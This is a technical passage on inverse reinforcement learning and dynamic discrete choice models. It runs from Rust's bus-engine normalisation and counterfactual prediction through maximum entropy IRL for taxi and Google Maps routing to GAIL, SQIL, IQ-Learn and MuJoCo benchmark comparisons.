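Even with 8,156 decisions and only two unknowns, Rust's estimates relied heavily on his assumptions about the form of the costs. If each of the two actions could have its own reward at each of the 90 mileages, there would be 180 unknown rewards and only 90 replacement probabilities to infer them from, so the analyst would have to supply the other 90 restrictions.

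Magnac and Thesmar showed that it is enough to fix the reward of one anchor action in every state. Kang's version of the proof also shows how to calculate the remaining rewards. Take "replace" as the anchor. Under a soft-optimal policy, log π(replace | x) equals Q(x, replace) − V(x). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

$$V(x)=r(x,\text{replace})-\log\pi(\text{replace}\mid x)+\beta\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,\text{replace})\,V(x')$$

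Once the analyst has fixed r(x, replace), V is the only unknown. There is one linear equation per mileage and, because β is below 1, exactly one solution. The other reward follows:

$$r(x,\text{keep})=V(x)+\log\pi(\text{keep}\mid x)-\beta\sum_{x'}p(x'\mid x,\text{keep})\,V(x')$$

A new engine starts from zero whatever the old one's mileage was, so the last term in the equation for V is the same at every x. If the replacement cost is also the same at every x, V(x) is a constant minus log π(replace | x). If Zurcher replaces the engine in 1% of months at one mileage and 7% at another, the bus is worth log 7 ≈ 1.95 units less at the second mileage, or about $1,450 for a 1975 bus.

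Rust estimated the replacement cost, RC, although Kang describes "replace" as Rust's anchor, with a payoff known in advance. Rust assumed that RC was the same at every mileage and set c(0) to zero. The second assumption is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward changes no decision, but the first could be false. If a more worn engine fetched less as scrap, replacement would cost more at high mileage, and the method would wrongly attribute the difference to running costs.

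Other normalisations would also produce a unique answer. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) covers a family of them, each of which fixes a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state. For instance, an analyst could require the rewards of "keep" and "replace" to sum to zero at each mileage. That would fit Zurcher's choices just as well but give quite different costs.

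### Predictions that survive a wrong normalisation

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) gives a general test for whether a normalisation affects a prediction. The analyst checks whether all the versions of the model that the normalisation treats as interchangeable give the same prediction. If they don't, any single predicted number depends on the normalisation chosen.

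Some predictions pass the test even though the reward is undetermined. As in the three-state problem, a reward that fits the old behaviour differs from the true one only by potential shaping, averaged over the old dynamics. Suppose a tax adds the same known amounts to both rewards. The difference between them and the dynamics stay the same, so the difference is still potential shaping and the two rewards still lead to the same behaviour. An analyst with the wrong normalisation therefore gets the right prediction. If the dynamics change instead, the two rewards can lead to different behaviour, as they did at the rebuilt junction. This can also happen if a policy cuts one kind of cost by a percentage, because that rescales the shaping for some actions and not for others.

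Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, derive the conditions under which behavior after a change can be predicted from observed choices, for almost any change an analyst might study. The prediction is reliable when an action is removed, but generally not when one group is given the rewards inferred from another. The second result is a problem for a learner that reuses a reward inferred from an expert.

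Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the difference with American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops and pay a cost when they switch use. An earlier model by Scott had set some of the switching costs to zero because nobody knew their values. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated these costs by using the resale price of land as a measure of its long-run value to the owner, and rejected the assumption that they were zero. For a lasting change in crop returns, the two models' predictions of land use were identical in principle and in practice, so the wrong assumption did not affect them. For a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax would cause, the models predicted changes in opposite directions.

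Their simulation of firms entering and leaving a market shows how such an error arises. The analyst has to assume a value for the firms' fixed costs, entry costs or scrap value. Suppose she sets fixed costs to zero. Being in the market then looks very profitable, so the estimated entry costs must be high to explain why more firms don't enter, and the estimated scrap value must be high to explain why firms leave. This model fits the data perfectly. But a subsidy that pays a given percentage of entry costs is too large in the model, because the entry costs are inflated, so the model exaggerates how much entry and exit the subsidy would cause.

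Rust's price change adds the same amount to the cost of replacement at every mileage. The theorem therefore guarantees that a wrong normalisation does not change the prediction, but only if the analyst knows that amount in the model's units. Rust converted dollars into units through his estimate of RC, which depends on the discount factor and on the assumption that replacement costs the same at every mileage. One unit was worth $746 in the forward-looking model and $984 in the short-sighted one.

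The Gumbel distribution is also an assumption. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, dropped it and asked what could still be inferred from choices like Zurcher's. They generated the choices from Rust's model with known costs, so they could compare their results with the true values. The choices were compatible with cost parameters five times the true ones and, when they also dropped the straight-line assumption, with costs more than a thousand times too large or too small. Yet the predicted choices in a changed problem could fall in a narrow range at most mileages. A reward with large errors can evidently still give fairly accurate predictions, at least for some changes.

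When several agents react to one another, even a simple tax has effects that can no longer be predicted safely. Each firm's rivals act as part of the dynamics it faces, and the tax changes their behaviour. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that additive changes whose effects are predictable for a single decision-maker are not predictable in such games, and that a wrong normalisation can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

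### Avoiding the inner loop

Economists have looked for ways to estimate these models without solving the Bellman equation for every candidate reward. Hotz and Miller published the best-known method in 1993. They estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data, as behaviour cloning does, and then use relations like the linear equation for V above to recover the rewards from this cloned policy.

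The method needs good estimates of the probabilities, even in states that the data rarely cover. Beyond 300,000 miles, Rust had so few records that a single bus could determine whether the raw frequency of replacement in a mileage band was 0 or 1. The equation for V uses the logarithm of that frequency, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an analyst would have to smooth the frequencies first. Kang adds that Hotz and Miller's approach relies on estimated dynamics, whose errors build up over roughly 1/(1 − β) steps when the analyst computes V by simulation. At Rust's discount factor, that is 10,000 months.

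Su and Judd (2012) proposed using a constrained optimiser for the whole problem. It treats the value at each mileage as an unknown alongside the costs, and maximises the likelihood subject to the Bellman equation. Rust's problem would have 92 unknowns (RC, θ and 90 values) and 90 constraints. The Bellman equation has to hold only at the end of the search, so the optimiser doesn't need to solve it exactly for costs that it later discards. Single-loop methods in machine learning use a similar idea.

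Iskhakov and four co-authors, including Rust, defended the nested method in a 2016 comment on Su and Judd's paper. They objected that the paper's comparison had used a slow inner loop of plain sweeps, without the Newton steps that Rust had used in 1987. This matters a great deal at a discount factor of 0.9999, where two Newton steps can replace tens of thousands of sweeps. But with a general-purpose linear solver, the work per Newton step rises with the cube of the number of states, so a step with 10,000 states takes over a million times as much work as one with Rust's 90 mileage bands.

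## Taxi drivers, Google Maps and the value of a route

Harold Zurcher had two actions and 90 mileage bands, while a taxi driver in Pittsburgh has more than 300,000 road segments to choose from and a new destination on most trips. A few thousand recorded trips aren't enough to determine a separate reward for every segment. One solution is to describe each segment by a few features, such as speed limit and number of lanes, and learn one weight per feature.

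### Matching the expert's totals

The guarantee that Abbeel and Ng gave for matching the expert's feature totals has a short proof. Let φ(s) be the list of features of state s, and suppose the reward is w · φ(s) for some weights w. The expected total reward of a policy is then w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted total of each feature:

$$\mu(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\,\phi(s_t)\Big]$$

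Suppose the learner's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's totals, μ_E. For any weights of length at most 1,

$$\big|\,w\cdot\mu(\pi)-w\cdot\mu_E\,\big|\;\le\;\|w\|\;\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

The learner therefore earns within ε of what the expert earns, whatever the expert's weights are. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* looks for such a policy as follows:

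1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below ε.
4. Otherwise, solve the control problem for those weights, add the resulting policy to the list, and go back to step 2.

The learner can draw a policy from the list at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that make the average totals match the expert's, so no single policy has to match them. Step 4 solves a whole control problem in every round, so the method is a nested loop, but it doesn't need much data. With three features, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated shortfall of a tenth of the maximum possible reward, Abbeel and Ng's bound implies that about 2,900 recorded trips are enough to succeed with 95% probability.

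The guarantee covers how much reward the learner earns, but not which routes it takes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drive in circles until it reached the month's totals for both. It would match the driver's totals but be useless for predicting the driver's routes.

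### Choosing among the policies that match

Ziebart and his co-authors proposed picking the distribution over routes that has the highest entropy among all those that match the totals. Any other choice would favour some routes for reasons that the totals don't support. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the method in full. Write ζ for a route, f_ζ for its feature totals and f̃ for the average totals in the recorded trips. The problem is

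$$\max_{P}\;-\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta)\,f_\zeta=\tilde f,\qquad \sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta)=1$$

Attach a multiplier θ to the matching constraint and η to the other one. Setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero gives −log P(ζ) − 1 + θ · f_ζ + η = 0, and therefore

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f_\zeta)}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\zeta'}\exp(\theta\cdot f_{\zeta'})$$

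The exponent is a weighted sum of the route's features, so the multipliers θ act as reward weights, although the problem was defined without a reward. Gleave and Toyer call this reading "(somewhat) justified" because the equations that follow resemble the ordinary Bellman equations.

When every turn leads where the map shows, a soft-optimal driver who does not discount future rewards would produce this distribution. Gleave and Toyer point out that uncertain outcomes add to the entropy of a route, so maximising that entropy would bias the model towards gambles. Counting only the entropy of the driver's choices avoids this bias.

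A small case shows what the principle does. Suppose a driver can take any of three equally long routes, with 0, 1 and 2 miles of motorway, and averages 1.5 motorway miles over many trips. All of these distributions match:

| Chance of the 0-, 1- and 2-mile routes | Average motorway miles | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 0%, 75% | 1.5 | 0.56 |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 11.6%, 26.8%, 61.6% | 1.5 | 0.90 |

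The last row has the highest possible entropy. Its weight is θ = 0.83, so each extra mile of motorway multiplies a route's probability by 2.3.

To find θ in general, note that the weights that solve the entropy problem are also the ones that make the recorded trips most probable. The average log-probability of a recorded trip is L(θ) = θ · f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's own average feature totals, so

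$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. In the example, θ = 0 makes the three routes equally likely, so the model averages 1 mile and the gradient is +0.5, which means the weight should increase. At θ = 1 the model averages 1.58 miles and the gradient is −0.08, so the weight should decrease. When the dynamics are deterministic, L has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

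### Counting routes without listing them

The expert's counts need to be computed only once, but the model's counts change whenever θ changes, and they depend on every possible route. A grid of 20 by 20 city blocks already has about 138 billion shortest routes from one corner to the opposite one.

Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every possible route by making two passes through the network. The backward pass starts at the destination and gives each segment a weight, which is the sum, over the available turns, of the exponentiated reward times the next segment's weight. The logarithm of that weight is the soft value function, so each step of the pass is a sweep of the soft Bellman equation with β = 1. The probability of each turn is its share of the segment's weight. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each segment,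 which gives the feature counts.

All this computation produces a single gradient, and each change to θ requires new passes. This inner loop plays the same role as solving the Bellman equation in Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm, but it also needs a separate backward pass for each destination.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected location data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them. Each route was described by 22 features: its miles on each type of road, in each speed class and in each lane class, and its number of turns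 of each kind.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* reports a survey that gave reason to expect noisy route choices. Among 21 students asked about routes between two familiar places, no more than eight favoured the same route under any conditions, and 15 changed route with the time of day or the weather.

For each test trip, the models received the origin and destination and had to predict the route.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
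|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by speed of road | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

Maximum margin planning finds weights that make the recorded route score better than every alternative, and it works poorly when the driver's choices are inconsistent. In the action-based model, which comes from Bayesian IRL, the probability of a turn rises exponentially with the value of the best route that follows it, regardless of how many good routes follow. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. The action-based model splits the first turn 50–50, so the separate route gets 50% and the two that share a street get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

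The maximum-entropy model's lead over the others was statistically significant at the 1% level, but it beat the action-based model by only one or two percentage points. The gap between all the learned models and the fastest route was larger. Every learned model in the table infers a reward, and none of the baselines is a cloned policy, so we can use the scores to compare ways of inferring a reward but not to judge whether inferring one works better than copying the drivers' policy.

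Ziebart and colleagues also made the inner loop of training much faster by considering only a limited set of reasonably good routes for each trip.

### Ten noisy turns, then the best route

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) worked with a network of about 200 million states. They considered a similar shortcut, learning to rank the five or so routes that the Maps service already returns for each request, but rejected it because the route people actually took was often not among them.

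Their algorithm, receding horizon inverse planning, shortens the expensive part of the planning instead:

1. For the current reward, use Dijkstra's algorithm (a fast and standard shortest-path search) to find the value of the best route from every segment to the destination.
2. Starting from those values, run H sweeps of the soft Bellman equation, and convert the result into turn probabilities.
3. Model the driver as making H noisy turns with these probabilities and then following the best route to the end. Do this from each point along the recorded trip.
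4. Compare the model's segments with the driver's, and adjust the reward.

The horizon, H, determines how much computation the inner loop needs. At three values of H, the algorithm becomes an existing method, and these three methods are the learned models from the taxi study. The scores below are the percentage of trips in nine test cities on which the predicted route exactly matched the real one, with the same type of reward model throughout.

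| Horizon H | Earlier method | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Maximum margin planning | 46.82% | 52.20% |
| 1 | Bayesian IRL | 49.88% | 55.46% |
| Best of 2, 10 and 100 | None | 50.30% | 55.64% |
| Infinite | Maximum entropy | 50.07% | 54.90% |

The first noisy turn provides most of the benefit. In the three-route example above, a horizon of 2 is already enough to give each route a one-third share.

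A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. An average driving trip in the data crossed about 100 road segments, so ten noisy turns cover only a tenth of it. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the shorter horizon may describe people better, because they weigh up the roads near them and use a rough idea of the rest. If so, solving the soft Bellman equation exactly takes more computation and gives a slightly worse model of the driver. But the accuracy gains are small and less certain than the saving in time. The advantage over the next-best method was 0.23 percentage points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Neither is significant at the usual 5% threshold, though Barnes and colleagues count both as significant and argue that their test is conservative.

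A finite horizon also removes a numerical problem with maximum entropy, whose backward pass may never converge without discounting. Suppose every junction offers three ways onward, each with a reward of −c. There are 3ⁿ routes of n steps, each with weight e^(−cn), so the total weight is finite only if c exceeds log 3, or about 1.10. Below that, the model's probability shifts to ever longer routes that never reach the destination. Barnes and colleagues prove the general version of this condition and report that their maximum-entropy runs were prone to sudden jumps in error when rewards were close to zero.

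The method is still a nested loop, since every adjustment of the reward requires a new search and new sweeps. To make it feasible at this scale, Barnes and colleagues also merged segments that have only one exit and split up the junctions with the most exits, which made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy. They then divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each. The final global model still took 1.4 years of processor time on V100 graphics chips, spread over a large cluster.

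### Where the gain came from

The training data were 110 million trips, recorded over two weeks while people used the app's navigation. The baseline was predicted travel time plus penalties that engineers had tuned by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

Worldwide, the share of driving routes predicted exactly rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 16–24% "at a global scale", but the 24% is for two-wheelers in the nine test cities, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. There were no worldwide data for two-wheelers. The drivers had navigation switched on, so some were presumably following the app's suggestions, and matching their routes is an imperfect measure of what people prefer.

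The form of the reward mattered more than the choice of horizon. In the test cities, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of driving routes. Receding horizon planning matched 45.5% with a linear reward, 46.3% with a small neural network, and 50.3% with the network plus a separate adjustment for every road segment. Those adjustments account for nearly all of the final model's 360 million parameters.

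Many of the largest rewards the model learned seem to correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large bonus that cancelled the error. In Syracuse, it did the same for a segment that is occasionally closed. That bonus improves route predictions on most days, but it doesn't reflect what drivers want, and when the road is shut it would send them there anyway unless the map recorded the closure.

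### New destinations and closed roads

On Google's road network, a complete policy would have to cover about 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs of position and destination, while a reward needs only one number per permitted move. Barnes and colleagues compute these numbers once, store them in a database, and use a fast graph search to find the best route for each request. They consider a learned policy too slow for a live service because it would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

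A road closure can change the best turn many miles away, so a model that learns turn probabilities directly needs separate data for each combination of closure and destination, as Ziebart and colleagues point out. With learned costs, the analyst deletes the closed segment and plans again.

As the three-state problem showed, replanning can fail if the learned reward fits the driver's trips but isn't the driver's own. Road networks are a favourable case, though. If each turn has one fixed outcome and the reward attaches to the move from one segment to the next, the rewards that fit a soft-optimal driver differ only by potential shaping. Without discounting, shaping adds Φ(destination) − Φ(origin) to every route between the same two places, so it can't change which open route is best, whatever the destination and whichever roads are closed. This agrees with Kalouptsidi and colleagues' result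 that predictions are reliable when an action is removed. A newly built road is harder because no recorded trip uses it, so the model has to infer its reward from its features.

The two studies tested only part of this. Ziebart and colleagues tested the taxi model on withheld trips by the same drivers in the same city. Test trips outnumbered training trips by about four to one, so many of them probably connected places that no training trip had connected, but the study did not score those separately. Ziebart and colleagues discussed closures and unfamiliar road networks but tested neither. Barnes and colleagues trained and tested on different dates within the same two weeks. They did not test closures either, and their baselines also lacked a cloned policy.

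Barnes and colleagues tested transfer between places by using the reward trained in each region to predict routes in the others. Accuracy fell, which they attributed to local preferences. But accuracy would also fall if the reward had been fitted to quirks of one region's map or traffic, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. The adjustments for individual road segments, which improved accuracy the most, can't be transferred to another region because each applies only to a particular segment.

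## Simulated robots and the methods that put the policy first

Researchers who train simulated robots, unlike those who study route planning, often compare IRL with cloning, usually in the simulator where the expert acted. Since the task doesn't change, the learner needs only a good policy. This raises the question of how well it can perform without an accurate reward.

Most of these tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Its standard tasks include Hopper (a single leg), Half-Cheetah and Walker (two legs each), Ant (four legs) and Humanoid. The state lists the robot's joint angles and speeds, the action sets the torque at each joint, and most of the reward is for moving forward. The expert is usually another program trained on the true reward.

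### How a cloned policy's mistakes add up

Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it stays upright, and a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in any state the expert visits. In the worst case, one wrong action topples the robot and it earns nothing more. It earns the point for step t only if it has made no mistake so far, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. Over a run of T steps, the expected shortfall is

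$$T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\varepsilon)^{t}\;\approx\;\frac{\varepsilon T^{2}}{2}$$

If the policy makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, it loses about 0.5 points in a run of 100 steps and about 48 points in a run of 1,000. The compounding error of behaviour cloning makes the loss almost a hundred times larger when the run is ten times longer. A robot that could always get up again at a cost of one point would lose only 0.1 points over the 1,000 steps.

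*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard bound on the shortfall, which is at most a constant times RTε when a run can earn at most R in total. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T and the bound grows with T². Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the shortfall does grow this fast in some problems with only three states. One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, in which the expert labels the states that the learner reaches by its own mistakes. The bound then grows only in proportion to T if mistakes are easy to undo, but the expert has to be available throughout training.

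ε falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. In the standard analysis, longer recordings don't reduce it, because the steps within a run are not independent. If one run in twenty starts on ice, ten recordings have a 60% chance of containing no ice, however long they are.

### Counting wrong runs instead of wrong steps

Foster and his co-authors found a better bound for cloning with the logarithmic loss, which most practical cloning already uses. The learner picks the policy that minimises the sum of −log π(a | s) over the expert's recorded actions. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner chooses from |Π| candidate policies that include the expert's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

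$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound now depends on the length of the run, T, only through R. If each step is worth one point, the bound grows in proportion to T rather than T².

The proof counts the runs in which the learner departs from the expert at least once. Until the first departure, both visit the same states, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever of them is in control. A run with a departure loses at most R in reward. The logarithmic loss fits the probabilities of whole runs, so the chance of a departure falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. The calculation for the toppling robot is still correct, but for a given number of recordings, the bound on departures makes ε shrink in proportion to 1/T as the runs get longer, instead of staying at one in 10,000.

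This result requires the learner to use the same policy at every step and the expert to act without noise. If the learner fits a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with T and the T² dependence returns. If the expert is noisy, the bound on the shortfall generally falls only as 1/√n, and the number of recordings needed can again grow with T². Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in the worst case, even one that repeatedly queries the expert. Soft-optimal experts are noisy, so the better bound doesn't cover them.

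In experiments with the MuJoCo Walker and an Atari game, the cloned policy's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run once rewards were on a common scale. But with a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the theoretical bound on the shortfall is about 140/n of the maximum reward, where n is the number of recorded runs. So it takes 1,400 runs to guarantee a shortfall below 10%, and the bound guarantees nothing for a single run.

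### A classifier in place of a reward

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), published in 2016, lets the learner practise in the simulator. It tries to match the expert's occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time that a policy spends on each pair of state and action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\beta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^{t}\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's totals for a few features. Matching the occupancy measure is like giving every state-action pair its own feature, so their guarantee extends to any reward function of state and action, though again only if the environment stays the same.

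GAIL works as follows:

1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record the states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to estimate D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the expert and not from the learner.
3. Reward the learner for pairs with a high D, for instance by −log(1 − D), and improve its policy by a small amount of reinforcement learning.
4. Go back to step 1.

GAIL is a single-loop method that also addresses compounding error. If the robot reaches states that the expert never visits, the discriminator's output D is low, so the robot receives less reward and learns to avoid those states.

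Given equal numbers of pairs from the expert and the learner, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. If the expert takes an action in some state three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the learner takes it three times as often as the expert, D is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. As the learner improves, both numbers approach 0.5. Once the policies match, D is 0.5 for every pair and the reward is 0.69 everywhere, so it no longer favours any action over another.

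At the rebuilt junction of the three-state problem, a learner that optimised this flat reward with an entropy bonus would choose between the turns at random and earn 1.000 per trip, compared with 1.762 if it optimised the true reward. In practice, training stops before the match is perfect, and the pattern left in the discriminator reflects the latest policy's remaining errors. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) warn, citing earlier work, that such a discriminator usually can't be reused for new tasks because it depends heavily on the learner's policy and the current dynamics. They add that adversarial training can be unstable.

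### One point for copying the expert

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), which Reddy, Dragan and Levine published in 2020, uses no discriminator. It assigns a fixed reward of 1 to the states and actions in the demonstrations and 0 to everything else, then runs ordinary soft Q-learning.

Unlike cloning, this simple reward gives the learner an incentive to return to the demonstrated states, so it can still teach the learner to recover from mistakes. If the robot has drifted three steps away and the discount factor is 0.99, getting back and then following the expert forever is worth 0.99³ × 100 ≈ 97 points, ignoring the entropy bonus, while staying away is worth nothing.

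SQIL's reward contains no estimate of what the expert wanted. It works like giving one point for every road the driver used, so it can fail in the same way when the task changes.

### Reward and policy in one function

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, start from the usual maximum-entropy formulation of IRL:

$$\max_{r}\,\min_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{E}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)]-H(\pi)-\psi(r)$$

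The averages are over the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, H(π) is the learner's discounted entropy, and ψ is a penalty that keeps the reward from growing without limit. The outer search looks for a reward under which the expert does well compared with every other policy. The inner search solves the control problem for each candidate reward.

IQ-Learn removes the inner search by changing the unknown. The soft Bellman equation, rearranged, gives a reward for any soft Q-function:

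$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a)$$

Each reward has exactly one soft Q-function and each soft Q-function has exactly one reward, so a search over Q covers the same ground as a search over r. But once Q is known, the soft-optimal policy follows directly. The most that any policy can earn from the starting state s₀, counting both reward and entropy, is V(s₀). With a penalty on the squared reward, whose strength depends on a constant α, the problem becomes

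$$\max_{Q}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\Big[r_Q(s,a)-\tfrac{1}{4\alpha}\,r_Q(s,a)^2\Big]-(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$$

Garg and colleagues prove that this objective is concave in Q, so every local maximum is a global maximum when Q is a table whose entries can vary freely. This guarantee doesn't hold when Q is a neural network. The method adds about 15 lines of code to a standard soft Q-learning program. With continuous actions such as torques, the log-sum-exp is too hard to compute exactly, so a second network approximates the policy and the algorithm alternates between updating that network and Q.

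The objective turns out to be close to cloning. Averaged over the expert's occupancy measure, V(s) − βV(s′) equals (1 − β) times the average V(s₀), because the values of later states cancel in pairs. Substituting this in, and using Q(s, a) − V(s) = log π(a | s), gives

$$\max_{Q}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big]-\tfrac{1}{4\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big]$$

The first term is the likelihood that cloning maximises. With unlimited data, the dynamics therefore affect the answer only through the penalty. With little data, IQ-Learn has another advantage over cloning. Its online version estimates the V(s₀) term partly from the learner's own practice, which covers states missing from the demonstrations.

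On small tasks, even the offline version, which has no simulator, matched the expert on Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum) and came close on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) after learning from a single recorded run. On Atari games, the version with access to the game used 20 recordings. It matched the expert on Space Invaders and came close on Pong and Breakout.

### Reading the reward back

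After training, the reward for a move from s to s′ is Q(s, a) − βV(s′). Garg and his co-authors call this reward meaningful and say others can use it for IRL. On Hopper, its correlation with the true reward was 0.99.

Zeng and his co-authors object that IQ-Learn's reward estimate depends heavily on the dynamics and doesn't strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which makes it unsuitable for counterfactual prediction or transfer. Their point about the Bellman equation can apply only when the calculation is approximate, because IQ-Learn defines the reward as whatever makes the equation hold. In practice, a neural network approximates Q, and the reward is a small difference between two large numbers. For example, a robot that earns 5 points per step at a discount factor of 0.99 has a Q-value of about 500. If the network overestimates Q by 1% in one state but not in the next, the inferred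 reward for that step doubles from 5 to 10.

Nobody disputes the dependence on the dynamics. Garg and his co-authors list it as a limitation that prevents straightforward reward transfer. A little algebra shows how serious it is. Since Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s), the reward for a move is

$$Q(s,a)-\beta V(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\beta V(s')$$

The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −V, so they do not affect behaviour. The remaining term is the log-policy reward from the three-state problem. It reproduces the old policy under any dynamics, so it does exactly as badly as the clone at the rebuilt junction.

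Averaging the reward over the old next states makes it a function of state and action alone, and gives a different result. Many such rewards fit the driver equally well, and the squared penalty selects among them. For the junction, the penalty is smallest when the reward divides the driver's preference evenly between the turn and the street, whatever the penalty's strength. This is the "half on the action, half on the street" reward from the earlier table, which leads to a random choice on the new layout and earns 1.000.

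The correlation of 0.99 comes from the environment in which IQ-Learn was trained, so it doesn't contradict this. When Zeng and his co-authors transferred IQ-Learn's reward to a robot with different dynamics, the resulting policy scored below zero.

### Five robots and one demonstration

Zeng and his co-authors also compared the methods without changing the environment, giving each a single recorded run of the expert. Their own method, ML-IRL, updates a reward and a policy in a single loop. They tested one version with a reward that depends on the state alone and another with a reward that depends on the state and action. They also included f-IRL, which learns a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state. The scores are total rewards, averaged over six training runs with 20 test runs each.

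| Task | Cloning | GAIL | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | ML-IRL, state-only | ML-IRL, state-action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,816 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-Cheetah | −2 | 3,302 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 1,113 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 1,154 | 4,363* | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 3,016 | 5,227* | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

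(*Zeng and his co-authors took these scores from the IQ-Learn paper because they could not reproduce them.)

Cloning fails on every task, and ten recordings raise it to only 7% to 18% of the expert's score. It is also the only method in the table that never trains in the simulator. The others trained there for one million steps on Hopper and two million on the other robots, so the gap could come from that training rather than the reward.

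The scores of the other methods support that explanation. IQ-Learn learns a reward that is unsuitable for transfer, but it scores much closer to ML-IRL than to cloning or GAIL on four of the five tasks, and all the methods except cloning score similarly on Hopper. GAIL does worse than IQ-Learn overall but still beats cloning on every task, and its score on Ant rises from 1,154 to 4,233 with ten recordings. ML-IRL and f-IRL differ by more than the reported margins of error only on Ant, where the better version of ML-IRL scores 4,984 ± 178 and f-IRL scores 4,572 ± 170.

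Zeng and his co-authors, who created ML-IRL, ran this comparison, and IQ-Learn's scores depend a lot on who ran it. Garg and his co-authors report that IQ-Learn scored 3,546 on Hopper, 5,077 on Half-Cheetah and 5,134 on Walker, also from a single demonstration. All three scores are higher than any learner's in the table, and the experts in the two papers scored within 2% of each other on these tasks. Zeng and his co-authors used their own, lower IQ-Learn scores for these tasks but the published ones for Ant and Humanoid. On Ant, IQ-Learn's published 4,363 was 93% of its expert's 4,700, while ML-IRL's 4,984 was 84% of a better expert's score.

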